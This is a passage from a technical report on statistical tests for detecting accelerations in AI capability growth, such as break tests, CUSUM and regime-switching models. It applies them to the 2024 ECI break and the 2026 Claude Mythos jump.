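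*TasteVal* (2026) searched for a break in the growth rate of AI systems' taste in experiments, requiring at least three models on each side of the break. To measure the uncertainty, it resampled the data many times and chose the break date again each time, which widened the interval for the doubling time after the break from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months.

### Breaks near the end of the record

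Searching only the middle 70% of dates leaves out the first and last 15% of the record. In a four-year capability series, that excludes the latest seven months, the period a forecaster worried about automated research would most want to check.

Searching for a break closer to the ends of the data makes false alarms more common. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, measured this by simulating 652 months of American productivity data with no break. A test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 5.9% of the time when it left out 15% of the data at each end, and 8.6% when it left out only 5%. With ten years of data instead of 55, the distortion was several times larger.

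A late break can still be real. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) searched to within 5% of the end of the same productivity series and found a break in the 1990s. Van Norden's simulations raised the estimated probability of getting such a result by chance from 0.16% to 0.97%, which is still low.

Andrews also designed a test for a change near the end of a record. It compares the latest forecast errors with the errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. If the latest six months produced larger errors than almost any earlier six months, something has probably changed. But van Norden points out that an increase in volatility can produce this result without any change in the drift. A positive result for AI could therefore mean that progress has become noisier, not that it has sped up.

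### Several breaks

A long series may have more than one break. In the 1990s, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual method for finding several breaks. It compares every way of dividing the series into a given number of periods and selects the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The number of possible divisions grows quickly with the number of breaks. Forty gains can be divided at three breaks in 9,139 ways. But every division is made of runs of consecutive gains, and there are only 820 possible runs. Bai and Perron's algorithm calculates the error for each run once and then finds the best combination, so adding more breaks takes little extra computing time.

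Each additional break improves the fit, so the forecaster has to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. A common shortcut is to find the strongest break, split the series there and test each part separately. Casini and Perron warn that this can fail for breaks in the slope of a line, which is a reason to be careful when fitting lines to the scores rather than averages to their gains.

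A drift that rises gradually is harder to detect with a break test, because no single date separates slow growth from fast. Van Norden reports that the economist Luca Benati found "surprisingly little" evidence of breaks in productivity growth with Bai and Perron's tests, and thought that gradual change could explain this. If AI feedback strengthens slowly, a break test might detect nothing at first, or a series of small breaks.

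### How a break can pass for noise

Economists test whether shocks are permanent or fade by checking whether a series tends to return to its trend afterwards. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that the standard tests can fail if they ignore a break in the trend, even with more data. If the trend shifts once, the series stays away from the single fitted line for years and looks like a random walk, in which shocks are permanent.

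Perron reanalysed 14 economic series for the US that earlier tests had generally classed as random walks. After allowing for a sudden drop in 1929, Perron rejected the random walk in 11 of them. The random walk was also rejected for postwar output after allowing growth to slow following the 1973 oil shock. In Perron's account, those two events had lasting effects and other shocks faded.

This conclusion depends on treating the two events as outside interruptions rather than unusually large draws from the ordinary distribution of shocks. Perron also took the dates of the events as given. Later economists criticised this and developed versions of the test that search for the date.

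Fitting a noise model with a single drift treats a change in the growth rate as volatility. Suppose a series has no noise and gains 10 points a year for five years, then 20 points a year for five more. The fitted drift is 15 and the estimated volatility, K̂, is 5.3. The model forecasts a gain of 45 points over the next three years, but the series gains 60. That 15-point error is only about 1.4 times the typical three-year error under the model, so the faster growth could be put down to moderately good luck.

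Ignoring a break in the growth rate can make a one-year jump look more likely and ordinary progress look slower than it has become. The last three yearly gains in the best ECI score gave a drift of 12.1 and a K of 8.1. If the slow first year belongs to an earlier regime, the other two gains give a drift of about 16.3 and a K of about 5.3. If these values were exact, the probability of doubling the usual yearly gain would be about 7% using all three gains and 0.1% using only the last two. Two gains are far too few to trust the second pair of figures, but the difference shows how much the odds depend on the treatment of a single break.

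A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and read a run of lucky shocks in a random walk as a new trend, especially when fitting straight lines to the scores. The usual formula for the standard error of a slope assumes independent errors around the line. In a random walk with 20 evenly spaced scores, the true uncertainty of the slope is about 5.5 times what that formula gives. Casini and Perron note that the standard theory of break tests assumes the errors don't follow a random walk. Testing the gains, as in the first example, avoids the problem if the shocks are independent.

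### How long detection takes

A forecaster who knows the old drift and the date when it may have changed can estimate how soon a change would show. If the drift rises by Δμ, the series will be ahead of its old trend by Δμ × T after T years, on average. Random shocks over the same time have a standard deviation of K√T. The lead grows faster than the noise, and it reaches two standard deviations when

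Δμ × T = 2K√T, so T = (2K/Δμ)².

With a K of 4 points and an old drift of 15.5 points a year, a doubling of the drift gives a T of (8/15.5)², or 0.27 years (about three months). A 30% rise adds only 4.65 points a year, so T is (8/4.65)², or about three years. T is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect.

The time needed to detect a change also depends on the square of K. With the K of 8.1 estimated from the last three yearly gains, it would take 13 months to detect a doubling of the growth rate and 12 years to detect a 30% rise.

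These times are optimistic even if K is right. The formula gives the date when the average lead reaches two standard deviations, so there is only a 50% chance of a signal by then. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping K at 4.

| Assumption | Time to detect a doubling | Time to detect a 30% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Known date and known old drift | 3.2 months | 3.0 years |
| Old drift estimated from five years of data | 3.4 months | 7.3 years |
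| Measurement error of 2 points in each score | 6.3 months | 3.4 years |
| Carry-over between years (θ = 0.63) | Up to 6 months | About 5.6 years |
| Unknown date, using Andrews's threshold | 6.9 months | 6.4 years |
| 90% chance of detection instead of 50% | 8.6 months | 8.0 years |

Not knowing the date of a change and requiring a 90% chance of detecting it both add to the delay. Under both conditions, a doubling of the growth rate takes about 14 months to detect, and a 30% rise takes about 13 years. These figures are rough because the threshold for an unknown date comes from long records.

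A short history can make a small change undetectable however long the forecaster waits. New data can't improve the estimate of the old drift, so the uncertainty left by the m years of old data limits how small a change the forecaster can detect. With a K of 4, a 30% rise in the drift can reach two standard errors only if m is more than about three years.

New models also arrive irregularly. The best ECI score changes only when a model sets a record, so a three-month window may contain only one or two new scores. One unusually good release could look like a new trend, or a real acceleration could go unnoticed because a company delayed a release.

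Van Norden's simulations for Canada provide a check on the formula. Productivity there grew by 1.4% a year, with a yearly volatility equivalent to about 0.85 percentage points. When growth doubled, van Norden's test took about six quarters to reach a 50% chance of detecting the change, which matches the formula. Detecting a 50% rise in growth took about five years in the simulations, compared with 5.9 in the formula, and detecting a tripling took less than a year. The simulated test was given the correct break date, so real detection would probably be slower.

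American productivity growth picked up around 1995, but economists and professional forecasters hardly changed their long-run estimates until 1999, according to a review cited by van Norden. Revised data can also reverse a finding. Strong evidence of a Canadian break in early 1999 vanished after a revision of the GDP figures in May 2002. Evidence of a break in AI progress could appear or disappear in the same way, because Epoch AI refits the whole ECI when new benchmark results arrive.

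### Monitoring a series as new scores arrive

Repeating an ordinary test after every release also raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Tests on overlapping data aren't independent, so the actual figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The CUSUM method, short for "cumulative sum", is designed for continuous monitoring. It adds up the amounts by which new gains exceed expectations. A common version is

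S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + gain − μ − a).

Here μ is the old drift per period, and a is an allowance for ordinary luck, usually half the rise the forecaster wants to detect. S falls back to zero when gains are ordinary and grows when they are repeatedly high. The test raises an alarm when S passes a chosen limit.

For example, a drift of 15.5 points a year is about 3.9 points a quarter. To detect a doubling of that drift, a forecaster might set a to 1.9 and the limit to 4 points. S then grows only in quarters with gains above 5.8 points. Gains of 5, 3 and 4 points leave it at zero. If the next three gains are 8, 7 and 9 points, S rises to 2.2, 3.4 and then 6.6, which passes the limit and triggers the alarm in the third of those quarters.

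If K is 4 points a year and the shocks are normal and independent, these settings give a false alarm about once every 60 years and catch a doubling after eight months on average. They take nearly seven years to catch a 30% rise. Lowering the limit would speed up detection but cause more false alarms. Van Norden notes that Andrews's search is generally more powerful than CUSUM for analysing a completed record.

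Monitoring also needs a fixed baseline. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a threshold for automated AI research based on measuring progress, setting a baseline trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. They warn that the baseline must cover a fixed period, or a continuous acceleration might never count as a break. For instance, if progress speeds up by 20% every year, each year looks only slightly faster than the last, but after four years the pace has more than doubled.

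### Testing for explosive growth

Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a test for a different kind of change, in which growth feeds on itself. Economists use it to look for bubbles in share and house prices. In simplified form, the test fits

change in y = α + βy(t−1) + random shock.

If β is negative, high values tend to fall back. If β is zero, the series is a random walk. If β is positive, the series is explosive, because higher values lead to larger increases. The test checks whether the estimate of β is too far above zero to be due to chance.

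An earlier version of the test used a window that began at the first observation and grew by one observation at a time, and it kept the strongest result. *Dissecting the dot-com bubble in the 1990s NASDAQ* (2022) explains that this version can fail when a series has several booms and crashes, because an early crash makes the whole record look stable. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (2022) describes a newer version that varies both the start and the end of the window, so it can isolate the most explosive period.

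To find when an explosive period began and ended, the forecaster fixes the end of the window at each date in turn and computes the test statistic for every possible start. The period starts when the largest of these statistics rises above its critical value, and ends when it falls back below. *Testing for rational speculative bubbles in the Brazilian residential real-estate market* (2014) used this method to estimate when a bubble began and when it collapsed.

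A positive β also resembles AI feedback, since the drift in the feedback model rises with the score. But if y is the time horizon in minutes, steady doubling is enough to produce a positive β, because a longer horizon gains more minutes each month. A forecaster would have to use the logarithm of the horizon, or ECI, so that a positive β means growth faster than exponential.

Even then, the usual critical values would be unreliable, because the test assumes that the underlying drift is negligible. That is reasonable for many prices over short periods but clearly wrong for AI capabilities. With a strong drift, the score rises almost in step with the date, so the test can't easily distinguish gains that depend on the score from gains that simply increase over time. The test can also handle several crashes, but this is less useful here because a record of the best score so far never falls.

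### A detector built for AI capabilities

Ho and colleagues built a detector for accelerations in AI progress. It fits two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models, choosing the break date that fits best. It reports an acceleration if the later slope is more than twice the earlier one. In the historical data, the later slope was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold.

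To test the detector, the researchers generated artificial histories in which capabilities rose at the usual 0.55 units a year and then suddenly began rising faster. One setup covered 600 models from 2020 to 2030 and 30 benchmarks of increasing difficulty, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detector had to recover the capabilities from those scores before it could look for a break, as it would with real data.

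With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the detector caught a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

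The detector also gave false alarms in artificial histories with no change, 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that progress has sped up, and the detector never misses a real acceleration. An alarm then raises that chance to only 12% at the average false-alarm rate, or to 27% at the lowest rate.

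One likely reason for the false alarms is that the rule uses only the ratio of the slopes, without accounting for their uncertainty. A few models that do well by chance near the end of the record can produce a steep second line. Andrews's method would require stronger evidence when there is little data behind the later slope. Ho and colleagues call their rule "ad hoc", suggest that better statistical methods could improve it, and recommend using an alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

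The detection times may also be too short. Ho and colleagues gave each simulated model an independent error around the trend. Such errors average out as more models appear, whereas the shocks in a random walk don't. If a lucky discovery permanently raises the capabilities of later models, a detection rule tuned on independent errors could wrongly flag it as a faster trend.

### What caused the change

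Convincing evidence that the growth rate changed doesn't show why it changed. Price data have the same problem. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI shares are in a bubble, notes that explosive prices can reflect explosive growth in the underlying business, especially in young technologies.

A faster drift in AI capabilities could come from AI systems doing more research, a sudden increase in computing power, a training method that people invented, or even the uneven spacing of the time-horizon scale. Any of these could produce the same F statistic at the same date.

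American economists ran into this difficulty after accepting that productivity growth had risen in the 1990s. In 2000, Robert Gordon argued that the increase was mostly confined to computer manufacturing and partly due to the business cycle. The next year, Martin Baily and Robert Lawrence found a substantial structural acceleration outside the computer industry.

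## Models that let the growth rate switch

A break test can show that AI progress has sped up, but it doesn't give the odds that progress will speed up again. To estimate those odds, a forecaster needs a model in which the growth rate changes at random. Several such models fall between those with constant noise and those with full feedback.

### Two growth rates and a chance of switching

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modelled the American economy as switching between two hidden states. Average growth is positive in one and negative in the other, with random shocks on top. The states follow a Markov chain, so the chance of each state next quarter depends only on the state this quarter. In Hamilton's 2016 survey, *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, growth in expansions averages 4.5% a year, and an expansion has a 95% chance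 of continuing into the next quarter.

The survey describes a dispute much like the one about AI. Some economists see a recession as a run of unusually bad shocks. Others think different forces, with their own feedbacks, become dominant in a recession.

Nobody observes the state directly, so forecasters use Hamilton's method to infer it from the growth figures. Suppose an AI capability series drifts up 8 points a year in its slow state and 16 in its fast state, with a volatility of 4 in both. Each year, it has a 10% chance of moving from slow to fast and a 5% chance of moving back. The forecaster currently puts the chance that the series is in the fast state at 20%.

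The first step is to allow for a switch before the next score arrives:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 10% = 27%.

The series then gains 15 points. A gain of that size is about 4.5 times as likely in the fast state as in the slow one, so by Bayes' rule the probability of being in the fast state rises from 27% to 62%. A second gain of 15 points would raise it to 88%. Hamilton reports that this method has tracked the official dates of American recessions very well, even when it used only the data available at the time.

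With the same switching probabilities, a series that is certainly in the slow state now has a 10% chance of being in the fast state next year, 18.5% the year after and 26% in the third year. In the long run, the chance approaches 67%.

The model can therefore account for the chance that the drift changes. From the slow state, making two years of progress in one year means gaining 16 points. Noise alone would produce that gain 2.3% of the time, but the 10% chance of a switch raises the probability to about 7%. From the fast state, two years of progress is 32 points, and the probability of gaining that much in one year is only about 1 in 30,000. The model has no third, faster state, so once it is in the fast state it is no better than a noise model with a single drift.

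### The data problem

Hamilton could estimate switching probabilities because the American economy has gone in and out of recession many times. AI has a much shorter record. If that record covers four years and contains one switch, like the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, the estimated rate is 0.25 switches a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.006 to 1.4.

At the low end, a four-year record would have only a 2.5% chance of containing any switch, and at the high end, only a 2.5% chance of containing fewer than two. The chance of a switch in the coming year could therefore be anything from 0.6% to 75%.

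Even this interval assumes that switches out of the slow state and out of the fast state are equally common. The only switch in the record was out of the slow state, so the best-fitting estimate of the rate of leaving the current, faster state is zero. It is also hard to test whether the record has more than one state. Hamilton explains that the usual test fails because the switching probabilities have no meaning if there is only one state.

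In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) deal with the missing examples by combining a prior belief about how long growth rates last with the length of the current run. If the current rate has lasted 32 months and the forecaster loosely believes that rates last four years on average, their formula gives about a 26% chance of a switch in the next year. If the forecaster instead believes that rates last 20 years on average, the chance is about 8%.

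A deeper problem is that these models can't estimate the drift of a state the series has never been in. Pesaran and colleagues assume that the drift after each break comes from a common distribution, and estimate it from the earlier drifts. This works if the record contains enough breaks. In their test on American Treasury bill rates, their method gave better forecasts than methods that ignored breaks, especially at long horizons.

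AI has had only two drifts, about 8.2 ECI points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 afterwards, which are too few to show what a third might be. If drifts are normally distributed and these two are known exactly, the next one has about a 10% chance of being at least 31, double the current rate. But it also has a 16% chance of being negative, which would mean that the best AI systems were getting worse.

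### One-off jumps and jumps that cause more jumps

A simpler option is to leave the drift alone and add occasional jumps. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, did this for share prices. Ordinary news moves a price a little all the time, while important news arrives at random, at a constant average rate, and moves it abruptly. The sizes of the jumps are independent. For a capability series, the equation becomes

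next year's score = this year's score + μ + σε + J,

where J is the total of any jumps that year and is usually zero.

These jumps can cause a peso problem for people who sell options, because their returns look unusually high until the price jumps. Merton showed that no estimate of ordinary volatility would protect them. Similarly, raising the volatility in a noise model of AI progress is a poor substitute for modelling the jumps.

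Jumps in Merton's model don't affect the chance of later jumps. In a Hawkes process, each event makes more events likely for a while. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, give earthquakes and their aftershocks as an example. The rate of events at time t is

λ + g(t − T₁) + g(t − T₂) + …

Here λ is the background rate, T₁, T₂ and so on are the times of past events, and g is the extra rate that each one adds, which usually fades with time. The area under g is the branching ratio η, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. Those events trigger others, so if η is below 1, one event leads to an average of η/(1 − η) more in total, which is one if η is 0.5 and nine if η is 0.9.

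If η is above 1, the rate of events eventually grows exponentially. If each event raises the score on a scale like ECI by a fixed amount, the score would also grow exponentially. The underlying capability would grow even faster, but it would not become infinite in finite time.

The model fits AI imperfectly because the extra growth rate fades. A fading boost describes a rush of follow-up work after a discovery better than it describes an automated AI researcher, which remains available once developed.

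Many analysts assume that η is below 1 before they fit the model. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) tested what happens when that is wrong. In simulations, η was 0.65 most of the time but rose to 1.35 for a limited period. A model with a constant η gave a typical estimate of 0.96, so a temporary runaway process looked like a stable one close to the threshold. Unmodelled changes in the background rate can also make a process look close to the threshold. For AI, a surge of investment in computing power could be mistaken for feedback.

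Sornette's method allows η to change, but it needs many events. By the paper's formula, a 50% chance of detecting an η of 1.35 requires about 60 events during the fast period, and the same chance of detecting an η of 1.1 requires about 600. No capability series has close to 60 large jumps, so failing to detect feedback this way would be weak evidence against it.

The method also has an unavoidable delay. Sornette applied it to the 2015 outbreak of the disease MERS in South Korea. People who fell ill from 28 May onwards infected far fewer than one other person each, but there was not enough data to establish this until 11 June. That delay is roughly one generation time, the time one round of infection takes. Hardly any method could have been faster, because the evidence consists of the infections that people go on to cause. Feedback in AI research might similarly take about one generation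 time to show up in the scores.

### Updating after each new score

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a model with no fixed list of states. After each change, the series gets new parameters from a prior distribution, independent of the old ones. The method tracks the run length, the time since the last change. Each new observation either extends the current run or follows a change, and Bayes' rule updates the probability of every possible run length. The forecast is an average over all of them. It is less certain just after a change, because there are few data on the new parameters.

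Suppose the old drift is 15.5 points a year, the volatility is 4 and the chance of a change in drift is 10% a year. If the drift changes, its new value comes from a normal distribution centred on the old one, with a standard deviation of 15. If the series then gains 28 points in a year, the chance that the drift has changed rises from 10% to 73%. With a 1% yearly chance of a change, the same gain would raise that chance only to 20%.

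In their study of daily share returns from 1972 to 1975, Adams and MacKay set the chance of a change themselves, assuming an average of 250 trading days between changes, so the roughly three-year record could contain several. For AI, a forecaster would have to set both the chance of a change and the range of new drifts mostly by judgement.

### The same one-year price, with different futures

The table compares these models, which all start with a drift of 15.5 points a year and a volatility of 4. Every row except the first adds an event with a 5% chance of happening each year, either a jump of 15.5 points or a switch to a new drift. The third row uses a simplified Hawkes process, in which a jump raises the chance of another jump in the following year to 50%. The three-year figures ignore the small chance that a doubled drift switches back.

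| Model | At least 31 points in one year | At least 93 points in three years | Are the yearly gains stationary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around one drift | 0.005% | 1 in 100 billion | Yes |
| One-off jumps | 2.5% | 0.04% | Yes |
| Jumps that make more jumps likely | 2.5% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Switch to a doubled drift | 2.5% | 2.6% | Only if it can switch back |
| Switch to an unknown drift (standard deviation 15) | 0.8% | 1.0% | Yes |

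The three middle rows give the same probability of two years' progress in a single year, but their probabilities of keeping up that pace for three years differ by a factor of more than 60.

In the last column, "stationary" has its technical meaning, which is that the odds of any pattern of yearly gains are the same whichever year the pattern starts. The drift can change, as long as the rules for changing it stay the same. Hamilton's model is stationary if its switching probabilities are fixed and the series keeps returning to every state. The model of Adams and MacKay is stationary if the yearly chance of a change is constant. A Hawkes process is stationary only if η is below 1.

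Basak and Lu show in *Stationarity of Switching VAR and Other Related Models* that a switching series can be stationary even if one of its states would be explosive on its own. Suppose each year's gain is 1.5 times the previous year's in one state and half the previous year's in the other, plus noise. If the series spends equal time in both states, a year in each multiplies the gain by 0.75 overall, so every burst eventually dies out.

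A stationary switching model can therefore assign a probability to a change in the growth rate, which a model with a single drift can't. But it assumes that such changes will be as frequent in the long run as they were in the past. With Hamilton's two states, it also implies that slow progress will return. If AI progress could switch permanently to a faster rate, the process would no longer be stationary.

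### Linking the odds to AI's share of research

None of these models includes the share of research done by AI systems, so the chance of a switch is the same whether that share is 1% or 90%. A forecaster can change this by making the switching probability depend on an outside variable. Filardo (1994), in *Business-Cycle Phases and Their Transitional Dynamics*, did this for recessions, using economic indicators. Diebold, Lee and Weinbach (1994) developed a way to estimate such models, as Hamilton's survey explains.

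The usual formula, which Estima, a maker of statistical software, gives in its account of Filardo's model, is

chance of a switch = logistic(c₀ + c₁z).

For AI, z could be the share of AI research that AI systems do, from 0 to 1, and the switch could be to a faster drift. A switch becomes more likely as the share rises if c₁ is positive, while the share does not affect the probability of a switch if c₁ is zero. A forecaster who uses the formula to predict the effect of automating more research is making a causal claim, which the earlier models did not require.

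It also means that the model is not stationary while AI's share of the research is rising, and that the odds it produces depend heavily on c₁. In the table, c₀ is set so that the yearly chance of a switch is 5% when AI does 10% of the research.

| c₁ | AI does 10% of research | AI does 50% | AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% | 74% |
| 10 | 5% | 74% | 99% |

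Past data can hardly distinguish these rows. Suppose AI did 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the research in four successive years, and progress switched to a faster rate once, in the second year. That record is only 1.7 times as likely if c₁ is 0 as if it is 10. A forecaster who first thought those two values equally likely would still give a 37% chance that c₁ is 10. The chance of a switch in a year when AI does 90% of the research would then be about 40%. If the forecaster had started with only a 10% chance that c₁ is 10, the chance of a switch in that year would be about 11%, so the initial belief matters far more than the four years of data.

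More data would help only if the outside variable is suitable. According to *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* (Filardo, 1998), the standard method requires the variable to be uncorrelated with the hidden state, given the observed data. AI's share of research could easily violate this condition. If progress has already switched to a faster rate, better AI systems arrive sooner and laboratories give them more work, which raises the share. The fitted c₁ would then partly measure the effect of fast progress on automation, instead of the reverse.

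Using last year's share is a common fix, but Filardo warns that it can fail if the observed series responds to the hidden state with a delay. Such a delay is likely for AI, because research inside a laboratory can speed up months before the resulting models appear in public scores. The alternative is to model the share and the scores jointly, which requires estimating even more parameters from the same short record.

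Even a valid estimate would not be enough for a causal forecast. Computing power and research staff have grown along with AI's share of research, so c₁ could reflect their effects too. A relation fitted while AI did a fifth of the research also might not hold once AI does nearly all of it, a problem Lucas identified in economic policy.

Better evidence on c₁ would have to come from the research process, for example from the experiments Cunningham and colleagues proposed. The forecaster would also need an estimate of the faster drift, since the formula gives only the chance of reaching it. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up from full automation is one candidate.

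## What the AI capability data show

The AI capability data contain one fairly clear change in the growth rate, in 2024, when AI systems still did little research. A second change may have begun at Anthropic in late 2025, after AI coding agents became useful to researchers, but its size and cause are in dispute.

### The break of 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the best ECI score had risen at a constant rate. Its data covered 149 models from the previous four years, 17 of which set a record. It fitted two connected lines to those 17 records and tried 5,000 possible dates for the break between them. The date with the smallest squared errors was 8 April 2024, when the fitted rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

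To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI resampled the models 2,000 times and repeated the fit each time. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1. The bent line beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised extra parameters. With the stricter penalty, the Bayes factor for the bend in the original data was 5.7. That would raise a forecaster's probability of a bend from 50% to 85%, or from 10% to 39%.

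Those figures imply an F statistic of about 10 at the best date. That is only a little above Andrews's threshold of 8.68, which is meant for longer records, so the ECI data alone give moderate support for a break. Epoch AI also found that progress on METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which gives some further support.

The ECI break came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The 90% interval for the date ends in August, also before the release. But Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so the fit could not include a jump. If reasoning models brought a jump of J points as well as a steeper slope, the two lines would meet J/7.1 years before the jump, where 7.1 is the difference between the slopes in points per year. A jump of about 3 points in September would put the break in April.

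### Eight curves and four measures

The two-line fit did not show whether growth had moved to a new steady rate or was still accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a broader test with eight curves.

| Curve | Formula for the score y at time t |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with an optional break | One line, or two if the data justify a break |
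| Slowly steepening line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch AI fitted the curves to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2's unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI judged the curves by hindcasts. For ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. It then added one more score, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the data ran out. The curve with the smallest average error ranked first. Epoch AI also checked whether removing individual scores changed the ranking. It prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

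The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. In Epoch AI's later figures for ECI, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. The split probably did best because it was the only curve that could jump. A smooth curve can only fit a jump as part of a steepening trend, so it predicts that the trend will keep steepening.

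The split depends on hindsight, since nobody fitting curves in mid-2024 could have drawn a line for reasoning models. It also can't isolate what made those models better. Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) at about the same time as they let models compute for longer before answering.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions, which may be why progress on the benchmark didn't speed up. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

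Several accelerating curves fit each of the other three measures almost as well as the split did. Epoch AI therefore concluded that progress had sped up but could not determine the form of the growth.

The three measures that sped up are also not independent evidence, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks with checkable answers. Either a general improvement in AI or a narrower improvement at such tasks would raise all three measures.

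The uneven spacing of the time-horizon scale is a less likely explanation for the break in that series. The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian identified runs from 2 to 30 minutes. The best horizon in Epoch AI's data was about 5 minutes in March 2023 and reached 39 minutes in December 2024. Models covered most of the easy stretch before the October 2024 break, so the uneven spacing would have made the earlier slope steeper and the acceleration look smaller.

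### Why the 2024 break is not evidence of feedback

Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, says the 2024 ECI acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. Popst relies on anecdotes to date that help, but no published account attributes the acceleration to automated research. The evidence suggests that it came from a training method that people developed.

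The faster pace could also be temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training, so developers could expand it quickly without using much more computing power overall. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a model's total training computing power by only 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that horizons grew about tenfold a year after the acceleration, compared with threefold before 2024.

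### The Mythos jump

In April 2026, Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored well above the company's previous trend. Anthropic had fitted a line to the scores of eight earlier models, and that line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

If AECI is about as noisy as ECI, the earlier volatility estimates give a rough idea of how surprising this jump was. With a K of 4 points a year, a random walk has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of gaining an extra 5.8 points in two months. With a K of 8.1, the chance is about 4%, so a jump that large would occur in some two-month period about one year in five. Whether Mythos Preview was a tail event therefore depends almost entirely on the volatility, which nobody knows well.

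In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the jump might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up after a slow period. Anthropic might also have increased the computing power it used for training by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. An increase like that brings future progress forward, but the company can't repeat it every few months.

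*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the training run at about 10²⁷ operations, a guess based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. That would be close to the industry's long-run trend, but might still be above Anthropic's own trend. The paper also notes that the score might be too high, because Anthropic could have optimised the model for its internal benchmarks.

These explanations lead to different expectations for the models that followed. The table assumes an old rate of 13.6 points a year.

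| Cause of the jump | Lead over the old line at launch | Lead six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky measurement | 5.8 points | About 0 |
| Computing power used ahead of schedule | 5.8 points | Shrinking |
| One lasting advance | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| Drift doubled from then on | 5.8 points | 12.6 points |

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, provided little evidence either way. It was only about one point above the old line, but it belonged to a smaller class of model and was not meant to beat Mythos Preview. It also came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, far too soon to benefit from any research that model had sped up.

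The public data were ambiguous through the summer. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the top ECI score with 162.5, less than a point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI still described the best score as rising in a straight line since September 2024. The next table shows average gains in points per year, calculated from Epoch AI's scores. The first column starts in February 2024 for Anthropic and in September 2024 for the other rows.

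| Best public ECI score from | Up to early October 2025 | From then to the latest record | From then to the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer | 12.8 | 18.2 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI | 12.8 | 21.1 | About 13 |
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 16.9 |

The second column makes progress look too fast because it leaves out the months since the latest record, and the third makes it look too slow because it includes the unfinished wait for the next one. Progress in Anthropic's public models had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 1.7, depending on the column, and progress in the industry's best score by 1.1 or 1.4.

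According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in pace. Its newer internal models do not fit that pattern, which makes a single jump less plausible. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

A jump could still account for part of the gain. By October 2026, Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 AECI points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, it adds about 14 extra points in a year, and the 5.8-point jump at Mythos Preview would account for roughly two fifths of them. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal models are versions of models Anthropic released,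 which would mean the new data contain fewer independent points than appear on the chart.

### METR's review of Anthropic

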